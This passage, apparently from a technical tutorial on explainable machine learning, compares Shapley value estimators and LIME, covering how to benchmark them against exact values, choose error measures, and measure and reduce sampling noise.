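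Sampling without repeats makes the standard error harder to estimate, because the draws are no longer independent. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) adapts KernelSHAP so that bootstrap methods for finite populations apply. The adapted method's estimates are about as accurate as those of the R package *shapr*, so the main benefit is the variance estimate.

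### Let earlier results choose the next coalition

All the methods so far choose coalitions without using the values of $v$, and they treat every feature alike. ShaplEIG chooses each coalition based on the earlier results. It fits a Gaussian process, a surrogate that predicts $v$ for every coalition and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Two coalitions count as similar if they differ in few features, and the method learns from the data how much weight to give each feature in this comparison. It then evaluates the coalition it expects to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values, and repeats.

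This takes a lot of computing in addition to the model calls. A run with 2,048 evaluations took up to 23 hours. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster version. It evaluates coalitions in pairs and models only the odd part of $v$, which halves the number of data points. It relearns the importance of the features only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two, and makes fast updates in between. On a crime dataset with 101 features, this cut the extra computing time from 18 hours to less than a minute. Over 15 test cases, the speedup ranged from 233 to 1,634 times, with about the same accuracy on average.

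ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. It matched the accuracy of OddSHAP, the strongest competitor, with as few as half the evaluations. Other estimators sometimes ranked higher, but only in cases with 20 features or fewer, such as a sentiment model with 14.

Whether the extra computing is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to evaluate $v$. In the larger test cases, it added about a minute to a run of 2,048 evaluations. At 0.01 seconds each, the evaluations take 20 seconds, and OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner. At 0.1 seconds each, they take nearly three and a half minutes, and ShapleyOG was more accurate than every competitor for the same total time. Even a fairly fast model can take 0.1 seconds per evaluation if each call takes a millisecond and each evaluation uses 100 background rows.

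ShapleyOG also returns an uncertainty for each attribution. This uncertainty comes from the Gaussian process, and its accuracy depends on how well the process's assumptions fit $v$, so it does not replace measuring the spread across repeated runs.

### Which estimator to use

The evidence for the newer methods comes mostly from their inventors. R. Teal Witter co-wrote the papers on LeverageSHAP, RegressionMSR, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG, and many of the test datasets appear in more than one paper. The limits in this table are therefore approximate.

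| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Linear model, or trees with a numerical output | Exact formula or TreeSHAP |
| Up to about 15 features, fast model | Evaluate all coalitions |
| More features, fewer than 10 evaluations per feature | LeverageSHAP |
| 10 to 40 evaluations per feature | OddSHAP, or LeverageSHAP for a simpler method |
| More than 40 evaluations per feature | OddSHAP or cross-fitted RegressionMSR |
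| At least 0.1 seconds per evaluation, up to a few thousand evaluations | ShapleyOG |

Evaluating all 32,768 coalitions of fifteen features takes 33 seconds at one millisecond per evaluation, but about nine hours at one second. The Python library shapiq includes LeverageSHAP, RegressionMSR and OddSHAP. Rundel and colleagues have promised to release the code for ShapleyOG. For someone who must use SHAP's kernel explainer, doubling the evaluation budget gives roughly the same benefit as switching to LeverageSHAP.

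If 100 background rows give a standard error of 0.05, as in the earlier linear example, halving the coalition noise from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the combined standard error only from 0.054 to 0.051. Doubling the rows and keeping the coalition noise at 0.02 would lower it to 0.041.

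## Test an estimator against exact Shapley values

Measuring an estimator's whole error, including its bias, requires predictions whose exact Shapley values are known. The test is to pick a few dozen such predictions at random, run every estimator on all of them at the same budgets (numbers of evaluations of $v$), repeat each run with new seeds, and compare the estimates with the exact values.

Doubling the budget at each step, say from 250 to 8,000, helps distinguish sampling noise from bias. If the error is all noise, the squared error roughly halves with each doubling. An error curve that levels off suggests bias, such as the bias of a tree surrogate without a correction. The curves of two estimators can also cross. RegressionMSR has a larger error than KernelSHAP at small budgets and usually a smaller one at larger budgets, so a test at a single budget could favour either. With few features,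 the largest budgets cover nearly every coalition, and estimators that never repeat a coalition become almost exact. Rundel and colleagues avoid this by stopping at half of all coalitions.

The errors are usually skewed, so a mean and standard deviation describe them poorly. Witter and colleagues report the mean with three quartiles, because a range of one standard deviation around the mean would often include negative values, which are impossible for a squared error. When Fumagalli and colleagues ran LeverageSHAP on 30 predictions from a crime dataset, the squared error had quartiles of 0.19, 0.27 and 0.58 but a mean of 0.75. A few predictions with very large errors pulled the mean above the upper quartile.

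Those quartiles describe the spread over predictions, which is wide when some inputs are harder to explain than others. A user can judge how far to trust a single run from a different spread, the one over seeds for one prediction. A report should make clear which spread it gives. The estimates themselves are also worth saving, because comparing their average over seeds with the exact values separates the bias from the noise.

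### Where exact values come from

When there are few features, researchers can compute exact Shapley values by evaluating every coalition. Two common test cases are the language model DistilBERT classifying film reviews of 14 tokens, which gives 16,384 coalitions, and an image classifier whose input consists of 16 patches, which gives 65,536. Once all the values of $v$ are stored, each run of an estimator can look them up, so hundreds of repeats take very little compute.

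For tree models, TreeSHAP gives exact values even with 100 features. The estimators being tested must use the same value function as TreeSHAP, including the same background rows, or the measured error will include the difference between the value functions. This mismatch is easy to introduce with SHAP's tree explainer, because it also has a path-dependent mode that fills in absent features using the training counts stored in the trees rather than background rows.

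Someone whose neural network has 40 features has two imperfect options. Grouping the features into about 15 blocks makes full enumeration feasible on the real model, but the blocks may interact less than the individual features do. Training a tree ensemble on the same data keeps all 40 features, but tests the estimators on a different model.

### Provable bounds for neural networks

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) offers a third option. Its algorithm computes a lower and an upper bound on each Shapley value and tightens them until they meet. It uses techniques from neural network verification, a field that proves properties of a network for all inputs in a region.

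To bound $\phi_i$, the algorithm starts with all coalitions that lack feature $i$ in one block. It lets each remaining feature take any value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) and computes the resulting range of values layer by layer through the network. This gives limits $\ell_B$ and $u_B$ on the marginal contribution of $i$ for every coalition in the block $B$, without evaluating them one at a time. If the limits are too far apart, the algorithm splits the block into coalitions with and without another feature.

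Suppose the splits so far have fixed $s$ features for a block, $r$ of them as present. The total Shapley weight of its coalitions is

$$\Lambda_B = \frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_B \Lambda_B\,\ell_B \;\le\; \phi_i \;\le\; \sum_B \Lambda_B\,u_B.$$

In the three-feature model $x_1x_2 + x_3$, with input $(1,1,1)$ and a zero baseline, feature 1 contributes between 0 and 1, so the first block gives $0 \le \phi_1 \le 1$. Splitting on feature 2 produces two blocks, each with weight 1/2. Feature 1 contributes 1 in the block with feature 2 and 0 in the other, so $\phi_1 = 1/2$. Splitting on feature 3 first would not have tightened the bounds, because the limits would still be 0 and 1 in both blocks.

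In the worst case, the algorithm keeps splitting until every block holds a single coalition. It saves time when the contribution is constant over large blocks. For a linear model, the first block is enough, and ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, can also finish early. Boetius and colleagues measured the time per prediction with 100 background rows and a limit of ten minutes. The percentages below are the half-width of the bounds relative to the network's output.

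| Dataset | Features | Full enumeration | Bounds within 10% | Bounds within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Automobiles | 25 | out of memory | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | out of memory | 49 s | 322 s | not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | out of memory | 13 s | not reached | not reached |

The 60-feature result is of limited use for testing estimators because its bounds of plus or minus 10 percent are far wider than a typical attribution. If 60 features shared the output equally, each would receive under 2 percent of it. The networks are also small, and the one for a mushroom dataset has a single hidden layer of eight units. The number of features alone is a poor guide to the running time. Replacing the mushroom network's ReLU units with smooth tanh units raised the time for exact values from 25 to 670 seconds, and on three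 other datasets with fewer than 60 features the algorithm found no tight bounds. But it found exact values for a digit classifier with 64 image patches in only 34 seconds, because the output was the same for many coalitions.

You can test an estimate against upper and lower bounds on the exact Shapley value, even if the bounds haven't converged. If the exact value lies between 0.29 and 0.31, an estimate of 0.35 has an error between 0.04 and 0.06.

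Boetius and colleagues point out that 100 runs of KernelSHAP on the mushroom data, at the largest sample size that fitted in memory, took 346 seconds, much longer than the exact calculation. That comparison puts KernelSHAP at a disadvantage, because Covert and Lee's batches give a standard error from a single run.

### Error measures that disagree

Suppose a prediction has five features, and two estimators, A and B, return these attributions:

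| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

With $e_i = \hat\phi_i - \phi_i$ for the error of feature $i$, the usual measures are:

| Measure | Definition | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | $\frac1d\sum_i e_i^2$ | 0.0040 | 0.0024 | B |
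| Relative squared $\ell_2$ error | $\sum_i e_i^2 \big/ \sum_i \phi_i^2$ | 0.071 | 0.043 | B |
| Mean absolute error | $\frac1d\sum_i \lvert e_i\rvert$ | 0.040 | 0.044 | A |
| Largest error | $\max_i \lvert e_i\rvert$ | 0.10 | 0.06 | B |
| Top-3 precision | share of the true top 3 found | 3/3 | 2/3 | A |

A has the larger squared error because two of its errors are large, while B has the larger mean absolute error because it has four moderate ones. A is better for a reader who sees only the three most important features, because B lists feature 4 instead of feature 3.

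The mean squared error depends on the units of the prediction. Switching from probabilities to percentage points multiplies it by 10,000. It also shrinks when the model has many irrelevant features. If a model uses five features, adding 95 that it ignores, each correctly estimated at zero, divides both the mean squared error and the mean absolute error by 20, although the estimates for the original five are no better.

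The relative error avoids both problems, but it becomes very large when all the exact attributions are close to zero. It also hides errors in minor features. B underestimates feature 5 by more than 60 percent, but this adds only 0.009 to its relative error. Top-k precision ignores the size of the attributions and depends heavily on the cut-off. With $k = 2$ instead of 3, A and B both score 100 percent.

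Some tests use a regression-objective error, based on the loss $L$ that KernelSHAP's regression minimises over all coalitions. The exact Shapley values have the smallest loss, so one can report the ratio $L(\hat\phi)/L(\phi)$. This looks like an independent measure, but with the Shapley kernel divided by $d-1$ as the weights, any estimate with the required sum satisfies

$$L(\hat\phi) = L(\phi) + \frac1d\sum_i e_i^2.$$

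The cross terms vanish because $\phi$ minimizes $L$, and with these weights each coalition size adds the same multiple of $\sum_i e_i^2$. On a single prediction, the ratio therefore ranks such estimates in the same order as the mean squared error. But its size also depends on $L(\phi)$, which is large when the features interact strongly. If $L(\phi)$ is 0.01, the ratios for A and B are 1.40 and 1.24. If it is 0.1, they are 1.04 and 1.02, so both estimates look nearly perfect.

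The identity is useful when the exact values are infeasible to compute. The difference in loss between two estimates equals the difference between their mean squared errors, and a fresh random sample of coalitions is enough to estimate that difference. The sample has to be large if the estimates are close, because the part of $v$ that no additive model can fit adds noise to the comparison.

### Eight games at about 100 evaluations per feature

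In papers on Shapley estimation, a "game" is a value function used in a test. Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators on eight games with 14 to 101 features, using 74 to 115 evaluations per feature. Six of the games explain tree models, and the other two are the DistilBERT and image games described above. The table gives the average rank over all eight games and the mean squared error on two of them.

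| Estimator | Average rank | Error on DistilBERT | Error on Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1.50 | 0.000046 | 0.13 |
| RegressionMSR | 2.62 | 0.000031 | 0.56 |
| LeverageSHAP | 3.25 | 0.000077 | 0.75 |
| Tree surrogate without correction | 5.00 | 0.00036 | 5.3 |
| Permutation sampling | 5.62 | 0.00062 | 2.7 |
| SVARM | 6.75 | 0.00037 | 15 |
| MSR without a surrogate | 7.75 | 0.00075 | 36 |
| FourierSHAP | 9.12 | 0.019 | 190 |

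MSR without a surrogate is equivalent to Covert and Lee's unbiased KernelSHAP, and its low ranking agrees with their results. FourierSHAP fits a sparse sum of the same kind of functions as OddSHAP, but has no regression step to make it exact when every coalition is evaluated.

OddSHAP's error is nearly 3,000 times larger on Crime than on DistilBERT. Most of that gap probably comes from the scale of the two outputs, not the difficulty of the games. A plain average of the eight errors would be useless, because Crime accounts for 99.9 percent of OddSHAP's total. RegressionMSR's error on DistilBERT is a third lower than OddSHAP's, but this would have no visible effect on the average.

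Ranking the methods within each game removes differences in error scale, but it also hides how far apart the methods are. OddSHAP was second on each of the four games with 14 to 30 features and first on each of the four larger ones. The fixed design that assumes no interaction involves more than four features has an average rank of 5.75 over the four games where Fumagalli and colleagues tested it. It came first on a cancer dataset, with an error less than a sixth of OddSHAP's, and ninth on DistilBERT, with an error 35 times higher than OddSHAP's. Average ranks over different sets of games aren't comparable. PolySHAP, a regression with interaction terms, has the same average rank as LeverageSHAP, 3.25, but PolySHAP's covers only the four smaller games, where LeverageSHAP averages 3.75.

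A geometric mean of error ratios reflects the size of the differences between estimators and doesn't depend on the scale of the errors. For OddSHAP relative to LeverageSHAP, the eight ratios in the study run from 0.60 on DistilBERT to 0.0015 on a real-estate dataset. Their geometric mean is 0.10, so by this measure OddSHAP's error on a typical game is about a tenth of LeverageSHAP's. Leaving out the real-estate game reduces the advantage to a factor of 5.4, so it's best to publish the individual ratios as well. Rundel and colleagues use both the geometric mean of the relative squared errors and average ranks for each game.

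### Do tree models favour tree surrogates?

Exact Shapley values for more than about 25 features nearly always come from tree models, and several of the best estimators fit trees to the sampled values. These estimators may well have an advantage in such tests because the models being explained are also made of trees.

The experiments by Witter and colleagues allow a rough check of whether the tree-based RegressionMSR has an advantage when the model being explained is also built from trees. They cover neural networks on four datasets with fewer than 30 features and random forests on four larger ones. At 40 evaluations per feature, LeverageSHAP's average error was 3.8 times RegressionMSR's on the neural networks and 2.7 times on the forests, so by this measure RegressionMSR had no special advantage on forests. The geometric mean of the error ratios suggests the opposite, at 3.6 for the networks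 and 7.0 for the forests, mostly because of one health survey on which LeverageSHAP's error was 279 times RegressionMSR's. Four datasets of each kind, with different numbers of features, are not enough to settle the question.

Boetius and colleagues used their exact values to test the same estimators on neural networks with more coalitions than earlier tests could enumerate. LeverageSHAP was again more accurate than KernelSHAP, but the accuracy of the tree-based RegressionMSR varied sharply between datasets.

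There is clearer evidence that testing on tree models favours methods that assume only small interactions. The larger interactions that made the fixed design perform badly on the two neural networks were negligible in the tree models, so someone who tested only on tree models would have chosen that design for the networks too. Tests used to choose an estimator for neural networks should include neural networks.

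### Evaluations or total time

Counting evaluations ignores the time an estimator needs for its own calculations. If an evaluation takes $c$ seconds, the total time is

$$T = m\,c + \text{overhead}(m),$$

and both terms depend on the budget $m$. On the larger games, ShapleyOG's overhead grows to around a quarter of an hour at 8,192 evaluations. At 0.1 seconds each, the evaluations themselves take 14 minutes, so the overhead doubles the total time. OddSHAP is less sensitive to this. Fumagalli and colleagues simulated costs from one second down to a millisecond per evaluation, and it kept its lead even at a millisecond.

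The relevant $c$ is the time per evaluation on the user's hardware. A graphics processor that evaluates hundreds of coalitions in one batch can cut $c$ by a large factor, which makes the overhead more important. It is safest to plot error against both evaluations and seconds, and to publish both curves with the time per evaluation.

The same budget per feature also covers a smaller share of coalitions in larger games. About 100 evaluations per feature cover 9 percent of all coalitions in a game with 14 features and practically none in a game with 101.

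### When the value function is noisy

These tests assume that evaluating the same coalition twice gives the same value. This fails if the software draws new background rows for every evaluation, or if the model's output is itself random. Suppose each value in the three-feature example carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Evaluating all eight coalitions once then gives $\phi_1$ a standard error of

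$$0.1 \times \sqrt{2\left(\tfrac19 + \tfrac1{36} + \tfrac1{36} + \tfrac19\right)} \approx 0.075,$$

even though nothing is left to sample. An estimator that never repeats a coalition has no special advantage at that point, and a flexible surrogate may start fitting the noise.

For the main test, it is therefore best to fix the background rows so that $v$ is deterministic and the same for the exact calculation and every estimator. A second test can add noise of a known size. Witter and colleagues did this and found signs that their tree-based method performs particularly well under noise.

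### Small differences in the code

Two programs with the same name can perform very differently if only one uses paired sampling. Paired sampling reduces the error more than switching from KernelSHAP to LeverageSHAP does, so a comparison that used it for only one of the two estimators could reverse their ranking.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, give a theoretical reason to test such choices separately. They prove that for a wide range of estimators, the main part of the mean squared error depends on the probabilities with which the estimator draws coalitions and on its explicit or implicit surrogate. KernelSHAP, for instance, has an implicit additive surrogate. If two estimators differ in both their sampling probabilities and their surrogates, a single comparison can't show which of these caused the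 difference in error.

Fumagalli and colleagues dealt with much of this problem by drawing coalitions with the same probabilities for the estimators with flexible budgets, and by giving every tree surrogate the same settings. Rundel and colleagues instead ran ShapleyOG's competitors with a software library's default settings. The first approach is better for learning which idea works, and the second is better for predicting the results a user will get.

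Chance also affects the results more than the published tables suggest. Witter and colleagues tested LeverageSHAP and a version of their own method that is mathematically identical to it when both use the same coalitions. With ten runs per dataset and different coalitions, the average errors on the four smaller datasets were 0.00063 and 0.00048, a gap of about 30 percent. Their cross-fitted linear method had a 17 percent higher error than LeverageSHAP over all eight datasets, which could easily be chance. Ten runs are enough to detect a tenfold difference but not a difference of 20 percent. More runs help. Giving the estimators the same predictions and, where their designs allow it, the same coalitions also helps, because much of the noise then cancels.

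### Shared benchmark software

The Python library shapiq, by Muschalik and colleagues, saves much of this work by providing ready-made games, including the DistilBERT and image games, along with a coalition sampler and implementations of the main estimators. Any new estimator that accepts a value function and a budget can run on the same cases as the existing ones.

Comparisons that use the same software also share its weaknesses. The sampler in the OddSHAP experiments repeatedly draws coalitions and rejects unsuitable ones. Fumagalli and colleagues note that a faster method exists, so their running times partly reflect the library. Defaults can change between versions, as they have in SHAP. If every new estimator is judged on the same few games, developers will tend to tune their estimators to those games. Adding a few predictions from the model that needs explaining, with its features grouped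 if necessary, is a safeguard that takes little extra work.

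## Check a LIME explanation for sampling noise

LIME estimates the coefficients its surrogate model would have after unlimited sampling. Those coefficients depend on settings such as the size of the neighbourhood around the input, and taking more samples doesn't remove that dependence. Checking a LIME explanation therefore means measuring how much the coefficients vary between runs with the same settings, and how much they change when the settings change.

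### The algorithm

1. Draw $n$ altered versions of the input. For text and images, each is an on/off pattern $z'$, and absent image regions take a reference value, such as grey or the region's average colour. For tables, the software draws each numerical feature independently from a normal distribution with the spread of the training data.
2. Run the model on each altered version $z$.
3. Weight each one by its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width.
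4. Choose $K$ features, usually with a lasso regression.
5. Fit a linear model to those features.

The last step normally minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl(f(z_i) - w_0 - w^\top z'_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda\,\|w\|^2,$$

where the ridge penalty $\lambda$, which pulls the coefficients towards zero, is 1 by default.

All the random draws happen in step 1, although some image segmentation algorithms add randomness of their own. The user or the software's defaults determine the sample size, reference value, distance, kernel width, penalty and $K$. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) points out that tables involve another choice, whether to divide numerical features into ranges. By default the software cuts every numerical feature into quartiles, so the coefficient for an age of 39 describes the effect of being in the quartile that contains 39. With this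 option off, the coefficient is a slope per standard deviation of age.

Later work found that LIME's sample weights can be a major cause of sampling noise, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the weights to make LIME fairly robust to it.

### Kernel width changes both the noise and the target

When samples have unequal weights $w_i$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

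the number of equally weighted samples that would give an average with the same variance. Take the three-feature model $x_1x_2 + x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ again, with a zero reference. If $D$ is the Euclidean distance between on/off patterns, $D^2$ is the number of absent features. The table uses each of the eight patterns once, with no penalty.

| Width $\sigma$ | Weight with 1, 2 and 3 features absent | $n_{\text{eff}}$ | Attribution | $R^2$ of the fit |
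|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78, 0.61, 0.47 | 7.6 | (0.56, 0.56, 1) | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 | 4.5 | (0.73, 0.73, 1) | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.018, 0.0003, 0.000006 | 1.1 | (0.98, 0.98, 1) | 0.99 |

These attributions use every pattern, so they have no sampling noise and differ only because the kernel width changes the target. A very wide kernel gives (0.5, 0.5, 1), which here equals the Shapley values. A very narrow one gives (1, 1, 1), the effect of removing each feature on its own from the full input. The linear fit improves as the kernel narrows, but it describes a smaller neighbourhood.

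With three features, the low effective sample size does little harm because every pattern turns up often. Adding 17 features that the model ignores leaves the target for the first three unchanged, but 5,000 random patterns are then equivalent to about 3,700 equally weighted ones at $\sigma = 2$, about 100 at $\sigma = 1$ and a handful at $\sigma = 0.5$. The standard error of the first attribution rises from 0.008 at $\sigma = 2$ to about 0.035 at $\sigma = 1$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the result depends mostly on which few patterns happened to fall closest to the input.

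The default for tables is much wider. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, give it as $\kappa = \tfrac34\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ features, with weights $\exp(-D^2/2\kappa^2)$. If the draws centre on the explained row, the effective share of the samples is approximately

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \approx \left[\frac{1 + 2/\kappa^2}{(1 + 1/\kappa^2)^2}\right]^{m/2}.$$

With ten features and the default width of 2.37, 5,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 4,460, compared with 30 at a width of 0.5. The default avoids most of this noise because it is hardly local. Papers define the width differently, so a value from one may not suit another's formula.

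### Do repeated runs agree?

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two scores from 0 to 100 for repeated runs. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the percentage of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. If two runs select income, debt and age, and a third selects income, debt and job tenure, the three pairs share 3, 2 and 2 of 3 features, so the VSI is 78.

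The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares each feature's coefficients across runs. It puts a 95 percent confidence interval around each coefficient, calculates the percentage of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap for each feature, and averages these percentages over the features. If debt has intervals of 0.17 to 0.23, 0.21 to 0.27 and 0.25 to 0.31 in three runs, two of the three pairs overlap, so debt scores 67.

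Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a credit model with 20 features, trained on data from Italian lenders. Ten LIME runs with seven features each took 10 to 12 seconds, and the indices separated a stable configuration from one with a poorly chosen kernel width and penalty.

A high CSI is easy to misread. Two correct 95 percent intervals for the same coefficient overlap about 99.4 percent of the time, however wide they are. A very noisy coefficient could therefore score nearly 100. The index falls when the runs scatter more than their own standard errors predict, and with narrow kernels this happens for a technical reason. The usual formula treats a small weight as a sign of a noisy measurement, while in LIME it means that a sample is far away. Stadler and colleagues use an error matrix that avoids the problem:

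$$\Bigl(\sum_i w_i h_i h_i^\top\Bigr)^{-1}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i^2 h_i h_i^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i w_i h_i h_i^\top\Bigr)^{-1},$$

where $h_i$ holds a 1 and the feature values of sample $i$. For a surrogate that is only a constant, this reduces to $1/n_{\text{eff}}$. In the 20-feature example with $\sigma = 1$, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.006 instead of 0.035. The intervals for the first attribution would then overlap in only about 38 percent of pairs, compared with 98 percent at $\sigma = 2$. A low CSI is a useful warning, but the plain standard deviation over repeated runs is easier to interpret.

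In a recent study, Patel measured run-to-run variation under more ordinary settings, explaining 120 predictions of a random forest trained on census-income data, with five runs per prediction and 5,000 samples per LIME run. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP. But KernelSHAP evaluated 1,500 coalitions with 40 background rows each, so it used 12 times as many model calls. Giving LIME 12 times as many samples would cut its standard errors by a factor of about 3.5, which could account for most of the gap.

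*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) ran each explainer 50 times on 50 cases from each of four datasets and counted how many top features had clearly separate distributions of attributions. With a random forest, LIME did at least as well as SHAP on 36 percent of the heart-disease cases and 16 percent of the mobile-phone cases. SHAP always did better on the other two datasets, because its values hardly changed between runs at the budget used.

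For images, the test should keep the segmentation fixed, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) specifies, because otherwise the regions change between runs. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten runs on each of 100 images with fixed regions. The rankings of the ten most important regions had an average concordance of 0.889, where 1 is complete agreement. LIME can therefore be fairly stable on images, but agreement could be much worse than this average on some of them.

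### Choose the width by its fit

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, turn the choice of width into a search. The user sets a minimum quality of fit, such as $R^2 = 0.9$, and the software looks for the widest kernel that achieves it. The idea is that widening the kernel generally makes the coefficients more stable and the linear fit worse. Since both vary between runs, the search uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the maximum of a noisy function. It maximises

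$$l(\sigma) = \begin{cases} R^2(\sigma) & \text{if } R^2(\sigma) \le \tilde R^2 \\ 2\tilde R^2 - R^2(\sigma) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

which peaks where the fit equals the requested value $\tilde R^2$.

They tested it on a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 health measurements, explaining the predictions for two people at $R^2 = 0.9$. An extra year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk for a 65-year-old and 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The explanation for the 49-year-old needed a narrower kernel and had low stability scores. The searches took 123 and 147 seconds, which is slow for a single prediction.

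The requested fit affects the attribution. In the three-feature model, requesting $R^2 = 0.9$ gives a width of 1.13 and an attribution of 0.69 for feature 1, while requesting 0.95 gives a width of 0.76 and an attribution of 0.85. Neither attribution is more correct, because they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes. The same applies to the age coefficients of the two people above, which come from different widths.

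OptiLIME also recommends dropping the ridge penalty. LIME's samples lie exactly on the model's surface, so they lack the noise that a penalty helps with. With a narrow kernel, the sample weights are so small that the penalty dominates the fit and pulls the coefficients towards zero. Without the penalty, though, the regression needs enough effective samples to determine all its coefficients.

### Decide how many samples to draw

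*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) automates this decision for the selected features. It builds on how the lasso selects features, adding at each step the one most correlated with what the surrogate hasn't yet explained. If the two leading candidates have similar correlations, another run may pick the other one, and the later selections can change too.

S-LIME tests the gap before accepting a feature. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the two highest correlations, and let $\hat V/n$ be the estimated variance of their difference. The choice stands if

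$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{2\hat V / n},$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5 percent error rate. The factor of 2 is there because the test asks whether a fresh run, with noise of its own, would make the same choice. If the test fails, the software estimates the number of samples needed and starts the selection again. With a gap of 0.02, $\hat V = 0.25$ and 1,000 samples, the gap is only 0.89 standard errors, so S-LIME would ask for about $1{,}000 \times (1.645/0.89)^2 \approx 3{,}400$.

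Zhou and colleagues ran plain LIME and S-LIME 20 times each on every test case. They compared the sets of top features using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two sets share divided by the number of distinct features across both. Plain LIME used 1,000 samples, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the breast-cancer model and 100,000 for a sepsis model with 600 inputs (25 measurements for each of 24 hours).

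| Top features compared | Breast cancer, LIME | Breast cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The sepsis columns describe one patient. For a second patient, LIME's index for the top five features was 0.18 and S-LIME's was 0.78. Much of the improvement must come from the extra samples, so the comparison doesn't show that S-LIME beats plain LIME with the same number of samples. With S-LIME, the user doesn't have to guess how many samples to draw, but the number still needs a cap because the test would never pass if two features were equally important. S-LIME also doesn't guarantee the order of the whole list, since it tests only the two leading candidates at each step.

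BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, introduced in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020), estimate the uncertainty in each coefficient by treating the surrogate as a Bayesian regression. The regression models the output as a linear function of the features plus an error with variance $s^2/\pi_x(z)$. The coefficients match those of LIME or KernelSHAP, but each has a credible interval, a range that contains the target with a stated probability if the assumptions hold. Calculating the intervals needs no extra model calls.

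One test compared 95 percent intervals computed from 100 samples with reference coefficients computed from 10,000. Across 13 groups of tabular and image data, BayesLIME's intervals contained the reference value 91.4 to 97.2 percent of the time, and BayesSHAP's did so 87.9 to 98.4 percent of the time. These rates are close to the nominal 95 percent, though BayesSHAP fell below 90 percent on both tabular datasets. BayesLIME treats weights the same way as the CSI formula, so its intervals can also be far too narrow when few samples have appreciable weight. Good coverage at one kernel width therefore doesn't imply good coverage at a much smaller one.

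The intervals also give a forecast. After $S$ pilot samples, the number still needed for a margin of $W$ on either side of a coefficient is

$$G = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2} - S,$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average weight and $s^2$ the average weighted squared error. (Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but the formula gives half of it.) With $s^2 = 0.02$, $\bar\pi = 0.5$, $S = 200$ and a margin of 0.02, it asks for about 1,340 more samples. On images of the digit 4, the forecasts ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the stricter settings, so one sample size can't suit every image.

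Slack and colleagues also report a 53 percent average gain in stability over LIME and SHAP. They measure stability by how much explanations differ between neighbouring inputs, not between reruns of the same input.

### Draw the samples where they count

Some methods change LIME's random draws instead of only judging the result. *GLIME* builds the kernel weights into the sampling. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) observed that LIME draws on/off patterns uniformly, then gives nearly all of them almost no weight. With 20 image regions, Euclidean distance and a kernel width of 0.25, a pattern with half the regions absent has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. One absent region lowers the weight to about $10^{-7}$, and only about two draws in 100,000 have at most one region absent. Because the weights are so small, the ridge penalty dominates the fit.

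Their binomial version instead includes each region with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and weights all samples equally. With unlimited samples, it would give the same result as LIME. In the 20-feature example with $\sigma = 1$ and 5,000 samples, it would lower the standard error from 0.035 to 0.009. LIME would need about 15 times as many samples to match that.

On 100 ImageNet images, LIME's top-20 sets had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 at a width of 0.25, even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME gave stable sets with 200 to 400 samples. This contrast is less impressive than it looks, partly because Tan and colleagues used Euclidean distance, while the LIME package uses cosine distance for images by default. Under cosine distance, the same formula gives a pattern with half the regions absent a weight of about 0.25, so the weights collapse much less severely.

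At a width of 0.25, GLIME's formula removes a given region about once in nine million draws. A run of 1,024 samples would almost certainly contain only copies of the original image, so the regression could not estimate any region's effect. The binomial version's reported agreement is 0.998 at that width and 0.661 at a width of 5. A score close to 1 may therefore mean only that the samples are nearly identical. If the goal is to measure the effect of removing one region at a time, running the model once on the original image and once on each of the 20 removals gives the exact answer in 21 calls, with no randomness.

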